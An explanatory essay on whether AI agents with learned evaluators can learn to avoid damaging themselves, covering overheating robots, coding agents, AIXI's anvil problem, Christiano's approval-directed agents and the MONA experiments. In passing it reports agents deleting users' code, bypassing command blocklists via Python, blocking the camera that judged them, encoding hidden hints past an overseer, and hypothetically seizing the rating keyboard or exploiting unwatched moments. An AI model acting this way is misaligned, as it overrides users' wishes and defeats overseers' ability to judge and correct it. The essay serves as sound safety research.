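# Can an agent with a learned evaluator learn not to damage itself?

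## Agents, learned evaluators and self-damage

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that receives information about its surroundings and chooses actions that change them. A walking robot is an agent, and so is a program that edits files on a computer. Both are physical things, and some of the actions available to them would damage them. The robot can burn out its motors, and the program's commands can reach the files, memory and machine it depends on. Engineers mostly handle this by hand, with a cut-out switch or a list of forbidden commands. Researchers have also asked whether an evaluator, the part of a system that scores, approves or rejects the agent's actions or their results, could learn from human judgements or experience to reject self-damaging actions. They have also asked whether this would require a theory of how the agent is part of the world it acts on.

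### The loop, and two ways to break it

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes the standard setup. At each time step, the agent takes an action, such as a motor movement or a keystroke, and receives an observation, such as a camera image. A policy turns the history so far into probabilities for the next action. In reinforcement learning, the agent also receives a number, the reward, with each observation, and training adjusts the policy to collect more reward over time.

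Coding agents run the same loop in text. A program called the harness sends the user's request to a language model, which responds with a tool call, such as a shell command. The harness executes the call, sometimes after asking the user, and sends the output back to the model (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*). One session can repeat this loop hundreds of times. The model usually receives no reward during a session, having been trained with rewards earlier.

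Self-damage is lasting harm that an agent's own action does to its body, hardware, code, memory or evaluator. A robot can damage itself just by walking. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) walked a Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot, at 1 m/s with a 5 kg load, using a policy trained without regard to heat. After 19 minutes the robot overheated and shut down, as it does when any motor reaches about 86 °C. The shutdown is protective, so nothing had broken yet, but sustained overheating can damage the hardware, as Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance with Residual Policy*.

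Overheating is hard for a learner to avoid because no single step causes it. Motors take tens of minutes to reach their final temperature, while a training episode lasts a few seconds, and 10 W of extra heating warms a motor by only about half a degree in 20 seconds. A reward based on measured temperature would therefore barely distinguish a gait that overheats the motors from a gentle one. Ségas and colleagues instead fitted a thermal model to recordings from a real robot, used it to predict where each motor's temperature would settle if the gait continued, and penalised the highest predictions. The retrained robot walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. Its policy never received a temperature reading, so anything it learned about heat came from the penalty the engineers had designed.

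In a computational example, one of 290 public reports of file misuse collected by Zhong and colleagues, a sub-agent (a helper that a main agent starts) deleted its own working directory. This corrupted the session and forced a sign-out, but didn't affect the language model, which ran on a company's servers. The maker of Cursor, another coding tool, confirms in the user forum thread *Agent gets confused when shell tool points at directory it removes* that once the shell's directory is gone, commands fail silently or hang. No message reports that the directory is missing, so the agent loses the feedback it needs to identify the problem.

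Accidents like this are a small part of the harm that coding agents do. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, confirmed 547 safety failures among problems that users had reported on GitHub. Of these, 134 involved destructive operations such as deleting a user's code, and 24 involved "environment corruption", where the agent left a machine or a build pipeline non-functional. Environment corruption comes closest to self-damage, though the agent may have broken a build server that it never needed. The counts come from user reports, so we can't use them to estimate how often an agent damages itself per hour of work.

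### How comparisons become a score

Engineers wrote the penalty on motor heat as a formula around a fitted model. Nobody knows how to write such a formula for much of what people want from an agent, so people usually train a reward model instead, a learned evaluator that gives a number to a behaviour or state.

Most reward models learn from comparisons. A person looks at two behaviours, A and B, and picks the better one. The model gives each a score, r(A) and r(B), and a formula named after the statisticians Bradley and Terry turns the two scores into a predicted choice:

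P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1+exp(-(r(A)-r(B))))

Suppose that in clip A the robot slows down as its motors warm, and in clip B it keeps up its pace until it cuts out. The untuned model scores A at 2.0 and B at 0.5. The gap is 1.5, so the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1/(1 + exp(-1.5)), or about 82%. The training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. If the person picked A, the loss is 0.20 and training moves the scores a little further apart. If the person picked B, the loss is 1.70, and training pushes A's score down and B's score up about four and a half times as hard. Over many thousands of pairs, the scores come to match the raters' choices as closely as a single scale allows.

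Equal scores give a probability of one half. The prediction depends only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score doesn't change it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) therefore calls a reward model a proxy, "not an absolute measurement device". Adding a constant does matter, however, for an agent that can die.

The formula also assumes that preferences are transitive, so someone who prefers A to B and B to C should very probably prefer A to C. Real preferences violate this, and they do not depend on score gaps alone, according to *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026). Raters are also fallible. They work under time pressure, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions that they may reward a confident answer that is wrong. For self-damage, the most important weakness is probably that ratings cover only what raters saw. If no clip shows a motor burning out,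 the network extrapolates the score for a burnt-out motor from other clips.

Researchers had already built prototypes that learned a reward from people's comparisons. In 2018, Leike and colleagues proposed scaling this method up to complex, general tasks. Their plan separated learning what to achieve from learning how to achieve it, with a user giving feedback while the agent trained. They bet that judging an outcome is easier than producing the right behaviour, and that a reward model with the right data would generalise well enough to remove a whole class of bad incentives, including an agent's incentive to switch itself off. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) calls reward modelling followed by reinforcement learning "a main approach" to training language models after their initial training on text. Developers now usually fit the reward model to a stock of comparisons first, then tune the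 language model against it. *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026) notes that the comparisons can come from people or from other AI models. The reward model typically scores written replies, and a bad reply during training leads only to a low score, whereas an action that breaks something has consequences beyond its score.

### Before or after the act

An evaluator can score the result of an action afterwards, score a proposed action beforehand, or veto the action. A score given beforehand is usually called approval if it is an overseer's rating or a prediction of one. A learned classifier that vetoes actions is called a blocker.

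Suppose the same sub-agent is about to delete the directory it runs in, which it has never done before. An evaluator of results can score the deletion only after it has run, and by then the session can no longer use the score of minus 100. An evaluator of proposals scores the command while the directory is still there. It might give the deletion 0.1 and a harmless listing of the files 0.7, in which case the agent takes the higher-scoring option and carries on. A blocker would also stop the deletion before it ran, but the agent would then have to come up with something else. If every option is bad, an agent that always takes the best-scoring proposal will still take the least bad one, whereas a blocker can refuse them all.

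Only an evaluator that scores actions beforehand can prevent a first fatal mistake. The agent's own past contains no such mistake, so the evaluator must learn to judge correctly from other agents' accidents, a person's judgement or a simulator. Scoring results is also useful in a simulator, where overheating does no real damage. Wan and colleagues used such scores to train their policy on 16,384 simulated robots, many of which started with hot motors, some above the safety limit. On a real Unitree A1 carrying 3 kg, the policy increased walking time from about 5 minutes to more than 13. An agent that can predict results can also apply an evaluator of results to its predictions. This scores the action beforehand, but is only as safe as the predictions are accurate.

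Hand-written vetoes can fail even though they act early. Several coding tools check shell commands against lists of patterns, some with more than a hundred entries. If a tool blocks rm, the usual delete command, an agent can still delete the same file with a line of Python. Zhong and colleagues count such filters, which match a command's wording and ignore its effect, among the causes of 52 of their 290 reports. A learned blocker might do better if its training taught it about effects. However it was trained, a blocker that judges single steps would be of little use for the overheating robot, because each step looks fine.

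### Traps and safe exploration

A mistake is fatal when no later action can repair it. A trap is a situation the agent cannot get out of. Wrecked hardware is a trap if nobody comes to fix it. A pit with smooth walls is also a trap, even if the robot at the bottom is undamaged.

Whether something is a trap depends on the surroundings as much as on the action. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that holds back every change until the user commits it, and tested it on 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In 8 of them, the agent noticed the damage and undid it. When damage can be undone, scoring results afterwards is good enough. But in the reports where the outcome was known, 40% of the harm was unrecoverable.

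Traps are especially dangerous for a learner, because a learner has to try things. A common method, epsilon-greedy exploration, picks an action at random a small fraction of the time. Say the fraction is 5%, and one of the 20 available actions is fatal. The risk per step is then 1 in 400, and over 1,000 steps the agent has about a 92% chance of killing itself. Other methods treat untried actions as promising until shown otherwise, which is worse when one of those actions is fatal.

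Safe exploration means learning about an environment without taking actions that cause unacceptable or irreversible harm. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) survey methods for this in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. Designers can hard-code an escape, such as making a robot helicopter climb whenever it gets too near the ground, which works when only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. The agent can start from an expert's demonstrations, practise in a simulator, or stay in a region from which it can recover. It can also ask a human before taking risky actions, but these may be too frequent or too fast for a human to check, and the agent must already be a fair judge of which actions are risky. They add that someone who wants to learn about tigers can buy a tiger or a book about tigers, and needs very little prior knowledge to choose the book. All of these methods use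 knowledge that the agent did not get by being destroyed. The important disagreement is about how much of this knowledge an agent needs and who can supply it.

### Agents inside and outside their world

In the loop of actions and observations, the agent and environment are assumed to be separate, with only actions and observations passing between them. An agent modelled this way is called a Cartesian agent, after Descartes' separation of mind from body. An embedded agent is a physical part of its environment, and the environment can change it.

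*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) uses two characters to illustrate the difference between Cartesian agents, which it calls "dualistic", and embedded ones. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, touches only the controller, and never has to think about himself, because nothing in the game can reach his brain. Emmy acts in the real world. She is smaller than the world she has to model, has no clean boundary between inputs and outputs, and is made of the same stuff as everything around her, so her own actions can alter her. The paper's example of an agent like Alexei is AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of an agent that considers every computable environment and maximises expected reward. AIXI is not computable, so none of the environments it considers can contain it. This leads to the anvil problem, the worry that a Cartesian agent may destroy its own hardware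 because it cannot represent that this would end its thinking.

Every real agent is embedded, even if its designers assumed otherwise, and some are embedded quite literally. *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (2026) examines agents such as OpenClaw, which run on a user's machine and keep their memories, instructions and configuration in files there. The agent has to rewrite some of these files in normal operation, and a permitted write can permanently corrupt its later behaviour.

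A Cartesian design need not end in self-damage. The walking robots learned to spare their motors in the ordinary loop, which includes nothing about the agent being part of the world. Such a policy treats a motor as one more object whose state affects the reward. But a corrupted memory file, unlike a hot motor, changes how the policy computes its next action.

The worry about self-damage therefore involves two questions, whether the agent can learn in a world with traps and whether it can represent that its own thinking can be altered. A robot at the edge of a pit faces only the first, and Alexei would face it too if his game allowed only one life. A coding agent that garbles its memory file but has a good backup from an hour ago faces only the second. The harm is reversible, but the agent that ought to notice it is now working from the garbled file. The anvil case involves both questions.

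A learned evaluator could help with either problem. It can pass on knowledge of traps from people or simulators to an agent that has never encountered one. It can also reject the deletion of a memory file even if the agent has no model of itself, much as the heat penalty protected the motors of a robot whose policy had no temperature input. This works as long as the evaluator was trained on something like the action in question and the agent can't modify the evaluator. If the evaluator is stored in a file the agent can write to, the agent can damage it too.

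## The AIXI agent that might drop an anvil on its own head

Marcus Hutter introduced AIXI in 2000 as a definition of the best possible learner, one that has unlimited computing power but starts with no knowledge of its world. Critics say such an agent could become a superb scientist and still smash its own computer to see what happens, while defenders say a human could teach it not to. Both claims depend on how AIXI chooses its actions.

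### How AIXI chooses

Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, defines the AIXI agent in one line. In each cycle, AIXI takes an action and receives an observation and a reward, until it reaches a horizon that the designer sets. Its hypotheses about the world are all the programs that take in its actions and return an observation and a reward after each one. A program that is L bits long starts with a weight of 2^-L, so each extra bit halves the weight.

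In each cycle, AIXI deletes the programs whose output disagrees with what it has received so far, and rescales the remaining weights so that they sum to one. It then considers every policy it could follow up to the horizon, calculates how much reward that policy would collect under each remaining program, and averages the results using the weights. It takes the first action of the policy with the highest average, and the next cycle begins. If we group together the programs that describe the same environment, AIXI follows the policy π that maximises

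V(π) = Σ 2^(-K(ν)) × V(π, ν)

The sum runs over every computable environment ν. K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program for ν, and V(π, ν) is the average total reward that the policy π would collect in ν.

Suppose one cycle is left and only two programs remain, one of 20 bits and one of 23. Both predict a reward of 1.5 if AIXI leaves a lever alone. If it pulls the lever, the shorter program predicts 1 and the longer one predicts 10. The shorter program has eight times the weight, so the expected reward for pulling is 8/9 × 1 + 1/9 × 10 = 2. This is more than 1.5, so AIXI pulls the lever, even though it will most likely get only 1.

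*From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that no agent can collect more reward than AIXI on average across all computable environments, weighted in this way. Programmers can only approximate AIXI, and by 2012 one approximation had learned Pacman, noughts and crosses and a simple form of poker from scratch. When the agent loses at any of these games, it loses points, but its computer is unharmed.

### The anvil

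Joshua Fox's wiki entry *Anvil Problem* traces the worry to a 2008 blog comment by Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of AI. Yudkowsky predicted that AIXI and AIXItl, a computable version that considers only programs up to a certain length and running time, would both at some point "drop an anvil on their own heads just to see what ...". His reason was that they cannot conceive that an outside event could change their own computations. In a 2012 book chapter, Roman Yampolskiy and Fox made the milder claim that AIXI would not care if an anvil were about to fall on it.

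AIXI tries an action only if it raises the weighted average of predicted reward, not for the sake of experimenting. It would therefore drop the anvil on its head only if enough weight lay on programs that predict a reward for doing so. The worry is that the calculation doesn't count the agent's death as a reason against dropping it.

Imagine a robot that runs AIXI and is holding an anvil over its own computer. Every program on the list supplies some observation and reward for the moment after the robot lets go. In one program the camera picture goes black and the rewards drop to zero, while in another the lab looks the same as before. The anvil doesn't stop AIXI from choosing in any of them, because the programs only receive actions and the choosing happens outside them. The formula also has AIXI take the best available action in every later cycle, whatever happened earlier. *Formalizing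 Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) describes this as a policy that nothing in the environment can overwrite.

The usual reading of AIXI assumes that observations never stop. Some programs do stop producing output, and treating the missing probability as the probability of death gives a different agent. Even on the usual reading, a black picture with zero reward forever would be a good enough stand-in for death. The important question is how much weight AIXI gives this outcome.

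Rob Bensinger, in the dialogue *The Problem with AIXI* (2014), argues that AIXI would give very little probability to a permanent blackout. In the dialogue Bensinger, who also speaks for Yudkowsky, debates Xia, an invented defender of AIXI. Every run of zeros in AIXI's past has eventually ended, and AIXI favors shorter programs. A program that continues the old pattern is shorter than one with an extra rule for a permanent blackout, which AIXI has never experienced. Bensinger's comparison is that if your toaster kept burning and cutting you in implausible ways one morning, you still wouldn't conclude that the universe will cease to exist if you try to make toast again.

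One reader of the dialogue replied that the shorter program is instead the one that predicts the pictures will stop. A program that contains ordinary physics already predicts that anvils crush computers, so it would need extra bits to make an exception for this computer and predict more pictures after it is destroyed. Another reader answered that every program on the list has to treat this computer as special anyway, because that is where observations come from and where actions enter.

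The dispute probably depends on what AIXI has already learned. If its best program reads the observations off a signal wire in the robot, then the program's physics determines what a crushed wire carries, and predicting a normal view of the lab would require an exception that makes the program longer. If AIXI has only observed the world outside the robot and its best program doesn't include the wire, a program that predicts more of the same is shorter. The lengths also depend on the reference machine that runs the programs, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, so a gap of a few bits may not mean much in either direction.

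### Training with a reward button

Hutter expected AIXI to need a teacher. In his 2012 overview, he imagines ASIMO, Honda's humanoid robot, with an AIXI brain. Its reward would depend partly on its battery level and the condition of its body parts, and partly on a teacher. Without guidance at the start, it would run out of battery. He thinks it would likely commit suicide if its teachers had raised it to expect maximal reward forever after death, and likely wouldn't if they had raised it to expect minimal reward.

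In the dialogue, Xia builds on this by proposing that a human watch AIXI with a reward button and a punishment button. The human lowers AIXI's reward a little as it starts to lift the anvil, and raises it as AIXI backs away from a volcano's rim. AIXI learns to predict the button presses and avoids whatever it expects to bring punishment. According to Xia, it doesn't need to understand that the danger is death. The human scores behaviour after it happens, but AIXI's predictions of those scores act as a learned evaluator that can judge an action beforehand. All of the evaluator's knowledge that anvils are dangerous comes from the human.

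Punishing AIXI for approaching a hazard works best when the hazard has a margin around it. If AIXI's job is to cure cancer, its trainers can punish it for going near a cliff. A robot that rescues climbers has to work at the edge, where one wrong movement is fatal. Xia suggests a long, supervised training period in which people tamper harmlessly with AIXI's hardware, for instance by holding a magnet to a fuse so that AIXI sees its right arm slow down. After enough of this, AIXI would have an accurate model of its hardware. Bensinger points out that tampering with AIXI's memory may also erase the lesson, and Xia answers that small punishments can keep AIXI from getting close to its memory.

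The trainers also have to recognise a danger before they can punish AIXI for approaching it. Xia replies that AIXI is best at generalising. If it has seen eight deadly things that hurt more as it gets closer, it should predict the ninth very well.

That is true, but AIXI learns to predict the trainers' button presses. Suppose a colourless gas corrodes the robot's circuits and none of the trainers has heard of it. They won't press anything as the robot rolls into the gas, and the better AIXI understands its trainers, the more confidently it will predict that they won't. Reward models have the same weakness when no rater has seen a burnt-out motor. Hutter's idea of tying reward to the condition of the body would help here, since a corroding circuit would lower the reward whether or not anyone noticed. It wouldn't help with damage that happens all at once.

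The mathematical results behind Xia's confidence also cover less than they seem to. According to *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015), AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, but generally not the value of actions it doesn't take. So an agent that has never jumped off a cliff might well judge the jump correctly, because a program with simple physics covers cliffs too, but no theorem guarantees that it will.

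Punishment may also stop when nobody is watching. AIXI can see that a hand moves towards the button each time it is about to lose reward, so it would correctly suspect that it won't be punished for approaching a cliff with no supervisor nearby. If it walks to the edge while the trainer is away, it loses no reward, and it deletes every program in which the cliff itself causes the punishment. It learns this faster because it generalises well. Bensinger adds that an agent which understands the button this well will sooner or later try to take control of it.

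### What the jump is worth

Even a trainer who is always watching has to decide how large the punishment should be. Suppose that AIXI is standing back from a cliff and can expect 100 units of reward before its horizon if it stays there. Its trainers have always deducted 5 units when it went near the edge. The programs it hasn't ruled out give a 1% chance that there are 5,000 units at the bottom, an expected reward of 50.

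If AIXI expects its ordinary rewards of 100 to continue after the fall, they count equally toward staying and jumping, so only the 50 and the 5 affect its choice. Staying is worth 100 and jumping is worth 100 - 5 + 50 = 145, so it jumps. If AIXI expects the fall to end its ordinary rewards, jumping is worth only 50 - 5 = 45, so it stays.

Between these extremes, AIXI stays if it assigns a probability above 45% to losing the 100. It is unlikely to assign one that high if Bensinger is right about program lengths. For example, if the programs in which rewards stop are ten bits longer than those in which they continue, AIXI assigns a probability of about 0.1%.

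The trainers could also make the punishment larger. Bensinger accepts that a punishment about as large as all the reward AIXI could still collect might keep it from destroying itself. If AIXI expects to lose 100 for jumping, the jump is worth 100 - 100 + 50 = 50, and it stays without having to represent death. Xia first suggests punishments that grow towards infinity at the edge, then withdraws the idea, because if an agent allows for infinite punishment, even the remotest chance of it will determine everything the agent does. A large finite punishment has a milder version of this fault, since avoiding it may dominate the agent's other behaviour. The plan also relies on AIXI, an excellent predictor, to expect a punishment that will never come, because nobody will be at the bottom of the cliff to press the button.

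Xia also suggests that designers could delete every program in which reward continues after the signs of imminent death, but then they would have to list every sequence of camera images that might come before a death. Another of Xia's suggestions is to start AIXI in a simulated hell, so that it expects to return there if its body is destroyed. Bensinger worries that this false belief might make AIXI avoid harmless things, or that AIXI might find evidence against it and drop it.

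The example favors the critics by giving the treasure a 1% chance. That corresponds to a program only about seven bits longer than its rivals, which is very little for describing a treasure that no observation hints at. A program that puts a penalty of 5,000 at the bottom would be about equally short, so the two would roughly cancel. If the punishments grew steadily as AIXI approached the edge, the simplest prediction would be more punishment further on. A carefully trained AIXI would probably have no reason to jump. But only these odds would protect it, because its comparison leaves out the 100 it stands to lose.

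Representing death doesn't fully protect an agent either. If the chance of treasure rises to 3%, the expected value of the prize is 150, and even the agent that expects to lose everything else will jump, because jumping is worth 145 and staying put is worth 100.

### Is the anvil an ordinary trap?

One reply is that the problem comes from learning by trial and error, not from AIXI's view of itself. Any agent that learns this way in a world with traps can make a fatal first mistake. Even a newborn who perfectly understood how minds depend on brains would not know that anvils are heavy. A parent commented under the dialogue that only precautions and constant watching had saved their children from such mistakes.

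We can test this by separating the two problems. Suppose AIXI's computer is in a bunker and steers its only robot by radio, so that a cliff can destroy the robot but not the computer. AIXI can represent the loss of the robot as a black picture, actions that have no effect, and no more reward. If it knows nothing about cliffs, it may still drive over the edge. This is purely a trap problem, because an equally ignorant embedded agent could make the same mistake.

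Another commenter imagined AIXI running on several linked computers in different places. When one breaks, AIXI's view from that place goes black and it can no longer act there. After a few such losses, AIXI could infer what would happen if the last computer broke. It would wrongly predict that it would go on choosing actions that do nothing, but it would correctly predict that the reward would stop, which is reason enough to protect the last computer. So AIXI's false picture of itself doesn't have to lead to self-damage here, as long as it loses some spare computers first.

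AIXI has more trouble with damage to its own decision-making. If someone crosses the wires to the robot's legs, AIXI can learn that "left" now means right, and compensate. But if a fault in its computer made it choose badly, AIXI would plan as if it could compensate for that too, because its formula has it choose the best action in every later cycle. Watching other machines break down wouldn't correct this mistake. The problem can arise without a trap, since an engineer might repair the fault the next morning. It does come from how AIXI represents itself, though according to Fox's entry, a more careful definition of how AIXI behaves after actions it would not have chosen may fix it in practice.

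Bensinger makes a similar distinction in the comments, between errors from ignorance and errors from bias. Every learner makes errors from ignorance, and more data reduces them. He argues that AIXI's starting weights are biased, and that errors from bias can persist however much data the agent gets. He says his criticism would be "very wrong" if AIXI started without a conception of death but eventually arrived at one.

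By that test, the anvil looks mostly like a trap. AIXI could plausibly learn to predict that crushing its hardware ends its rewards if it had spare computers, magnets on fuses and a patient teacher. An agent that had none of these would be in danger however it modelled itself. Bensinger's case is much stronger for drugs, lost memories and faulty reasoning, where the agent survives but chooses differently afterwards.

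Nobody has proved that AIXI would drop the anvil. Its definition doesn't guarantee that it will protect its computer, but that is much weaker than showing that AIXI will destroy it. Yudkowsky's prediction holds only if some program that predicts enough reward for dropping the anvil still has enough weight when AIXI is holding one, and that depends on the agent's history.

Wyeth and Hutter set out to prove that AIXI fails in the ways people commonly claim. Their theorems are about prediction in a variant of AIXI that treats its own actions as part of the sequence it predicts. They show that this variant can fail to learn a very simple environment that returns each action as the next reward. However, the proof lets an adversary pick the actions, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent's own choices would ever produce such a sequence.

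A commenter on the dialogue who had discussed the anvil problem with Hutter reported that Hutter didn't expect it to matter in practice, because AIXI would see its own hand through its camera, as we see ours when we write, and so form a model of its body. Hutter was more cautious in print. His 2012 list of questions to consider before letting an AIXI robot loose includes whether an agent can learn self-preservation or whether at least part of it has to be innate.

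## Christiano's approval-directed agent

AIXI learns what its trainers punish, but it still plans for whatever reward it might collect after the fall. In 2014 Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, proposed an agent that predicts how a person would rate each available action and takes the one with the highest predicted rating, instead of planning for reward. The fullest copy of the proposal is *Approval directed agents* on Arbital, a wiki that hosted much of this debate. In it, the agent, Arthur, estimates the rating that the person, Hugh, would give each action if he considered it at length.

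### Learning approval from examples

How Arthur makes this estimate depends on the tools its designers have. In the easiest case, they have a system that can assign a probability to any English sentence. For every action, they have it predict how Hugh would rate the action from 0 to 1 if he understood the situation and had a few hours to decide. The real Hugh does nothing, so he can oversee many Arthurs at once. The imagined Hugh can have assistants, powerful computers and more time than any real supervisor could spare.

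In the hardest case Christiano considers, the designers have only a function learner, which takes examples of inputs and outputs and guesses the output for a new input. Arthur keeps a probabilistic model of its observations and Hugh's ratings. At each time step, it takes the action with the highest expected rating and records what it observes next. Hugh can enter a rating whenever he likes, for any action at any time step, and Arthur updates its model.

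Hugh can rate actions that Arthur never took, so he can mark a fatal action as bad without a computer being destroyed. Suppose Arthur controls the robot that is holding an anvil over Arthur's own computer. Hugh has already given low ratings to pouring coffee into a server and to backing a forklift into a rack of machines. From these, Arthur might predict a rating of 0.03 for letting go of the anvil and 0.9 for putting it on the floor, so Arthur puts it on the floor. Arthur doesn't have to predict what its camera would show afterwards, or represent that it makes its choices inside the computer. The low predicted rating reflects Hugh's knowledge that anvils crush computers and that Arthur runs on one.

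The treasure that lured AIXI over the cliff matters to Arthur only if Hugh would think it worth risking a robot, because Arthur considers only the rating for the present action. Hugh also doesn't have to stand guard the way AIXI's trainer did with the reward button, because Arthur predicts what Hugh would enter if he entered anything.

Christiano was less comfortable with this version than with the others, and wouldn't have used it where the stakes were high. A clever enough Arthur would learn that a "rating" is whatever someone eventually types in, so the ratings it predicts would depend on who it expects to be typing. Suppose Hugh would give 0.9 to leaving the keyboard alone and 0.1 to seizing it, while a seized keyboard would produce 0 and 1 respectively. A version of AIXI that looked one step ahead would compare 0.9 with 1 and seize the keyboard. Arthur instead uses the same forecast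 of who will be typing for both actions. If it thinks a seizure has probability p, it expects a rating of 0.9(1-p) for leaving the keyboard alone and 0.1(1-p) + p for seizing it. It leaves the keyboard alone as long as p is below about 44%. Above that, it seizes the keyboard and so makes its own forecast come true. Christiano has acknowledged this problem, and one of his defences is to make each action too small to accomplish a takeover by itself.

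### The bridge

Hugh also has to decide what his ratings measure. In Christiano's example, Arthur is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it thinks Hugh knows for certain whether the bridge will hold. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to the rest. Crossing then gets 1 if the bridge will hold and 0 if it will collapse, and a detour gets the opposite rating. The expected ratings are therefore 0.99 for crossing and 0.01 for the detour, so Arthur crosses. It would still cross if the chance of collapse were 49%, because the expected ratings measure how likely each action is to be the best one, but not how bad a collapse would be.

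One remedy is to scale the ratings to the harm. Suppose the detour adds an hour and wrecking the robot wastes 1,000 hours of work. Hugh can rate a safe crossing 1, the detour 0.999 and a crossing that ends in the river 0. Crossing still has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur takes the detour. It would cross only if the chance of collapse were below 0.1%, where the expected loss is less than an hour.

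Hugh could also rate the decision by the information Arthur had, and give crossing a high rating only if Arthur knows that the bridge is safe. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both. The scaled ratings differ by only 0.009 here, so a learned evaluator with typical errors of 0.02 could easily rank them in the wrong order. Rating the decision by Arthur's information leaves a wide gap between the two options, but Hugh must then understand what Arthur believes.

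A reward model that learns from comparisons can have the same fault as the all-or-nothing ratings. For example, the raters might know the condition of every bridge, while the model sees only the road leading up to it. If the raters prefer crossing in 99 comparisons out of 100, the data record those preferences but not the 1,000 hours, so the Bradley-Terry formula scores crossing about 4.6 points (the natural logarithm of 99) above the detour.

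### What the ratings can't cover

Christiano says that the quality of Arthur's decisions is limited by "the minimum of Arthur's ability and Hugh's ability". Arthur could therefore damage itself knowingly. Suppose it has worked out from its own sensors that the colourless gas corrodes circuits, but Hugh believes the gas is harmless. If Arthur expects Hugh to go on believing this, it predicts a good rating for rolling into the gas, so it rolls in.

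An imagined Hugh with a laboratory and a month to spare would presumably discover the danger. But Arthur would then have to predict what Hugh would find, which may be about as hard as doing the research. Arthur could instead explain its reasoning to the real Hugh before he rates the action. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) allow for such explanations in *MONA* but warn that they can also help an agent win approval for a bad action.

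The MONA experiments are the closest anyone has come to training Christiano's agent on purpose, although a learned approval classifier now also screens the actions of the coding agent Claude Code. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with all the reward that follows it. A MONA agent is trained only on the reward for the current step plus an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be later. In one test, an agent on a grid had to push one of two boxes into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. The agent got 1 point per box and lost 0.01 per step. When ordinary training credited actions with rewards far enough in the future, the agent learned to block the camera with one box and then push both into the hole. The MONA agent never learned to do this.

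By blocking the camera, the agent disabled part of the equipment used to judge it, though this did no lasting harm. The approval scores that prevented this came from a policy that already behaved as intended, so the experimenters supplied the knowledge of how to behave. Even when they added a lot of noise to the scores, they could still find a planning horizon longer than one step at which the agent did the task well and left the camera alone.

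The method protects only against schemes that need at least two steps. If the overseer wrongly approves of a single action, the agent learns to take it. Dropping an anvil on itself is a single action, so the agent's safety depends on the overseer rating that action correctly.

Farquhar and colleagues also found that approval has to come from the overseer's judgement of a plan, not from the plan's results. In another test, a language model rewrote loan applications to leave out the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from the rewritten text. When the researchers based approval of each rewrite on the decision a frozen copy of the model reached from it, the agent learned to hint at nationality through the rewrite's tone, because the hints led to better-scoring decisions. Christiano had included hindsight among the aids Hugh might use. If this result carries over to self-damage,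 an overseer who waits to see whether the machine breaks gives up some of the protection, even though breakages are the best evidence there is. Breakages in other machines should still be safe to learn from.

Some operations never get a rating. Arthur's computer has to move numbers between registers to decide whether Hugh would approve of moving one, so rating every such operation would lead to an infinite regress. Christiano answers that programs perform these operations because a programmer chose the instructions, and that the same is true of goal-directed agents. This is fair, but it leaves hardware that wears out unprotected. Suppose Arthur saves its notes to a flash drive that tolerates a limited number of writes. Hugh could approve or reject a rule about how often to save, but nobody will rate each write. Engineers have to protect the drive with a limit they set by hand.

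The evaluator also runs on Arthur's computer. This causes no problem in the anvil case, because Arthur predicts the rating while the computer is still intact. Gradual damage is more dangerous, because if a write that looked acceptable corrupts some of the stored ratings, a slightly worse evaluator judges the next write. Christiano suggests that in high-stakes settings Hugh should sometimes make Arthur consult him in person, even when Arthur can correctly predict his answer. He meant this to catch an Arthur that is wrongly confident about what Hugh wants. It would also catch a damaged evaluator, provided the damage hadn't affected the instruction to consult Hugh.

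### Learning or theory

Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about how much of this to leave to learning. In *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI* (2016), Yudkowsky listed problems to solve before anyone could safely ask a powerful AI to paint every car pink. In one example, an AI that has seen 20 good burritos should make a 21st much like them, without anyone having to show it a poisoned one labelled "bad". Yudkowsky wanted researchers to work out how an AI could learn "conservative" concepts, which are simple but admit as few new cases as possible. An agent that stayed this close to approved actions might not need an example of a wrecked computer to avoid damaging its own.

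Christiano replied that he would mostly leave this kind of caution to the learner, as long as people had some process that could judge a burrito correctly given enough time. He took the same view of most problems on the list. In a comment on Arbital, he said he would like a human to reject plans with huge side effects and the agent to learn from those rejections. He called which parts are hard "an empirical question" once researchers have set everything up as a learning problem. He argued that hand-coding has a poor record compared with learning, and that today's researchers should concentrate on whatever learning can't solve, since later researchers will have better learning systems.

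Yudkowsky answered that he and Christiano might not be able to test their disagreement in time. If a simple system fails, Christiano can say that more predictive power will fix it, and even if he is right, the world may end first. If a toy system succeeds, Yudkowsky can say that its test problems were the same as its training problems. Neither result would test the step that matters. Yudkowsky did not object to trying both approaches in parallel. He returns to this worry about testing in *AGI Ruin*, where he compares alignment to the decades when researchers built neural networks from fragile components because nobody had yet found the simple ones that work better. He expects the same clumsiness "on the first critical try".

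Christiano's argument is stronger for ordinary self-damage. Small robots and cheap computers are replaceable, so researchers can leave a whole class of hazards out of the training data and test whether the evaluator still rejects them. If it doesn't, they lose one machine. Yudkowsky's argument is stronger for an agent so powerful that nobody could undo the consequences, or for damage to kinds of reasoning that small systems don't have.

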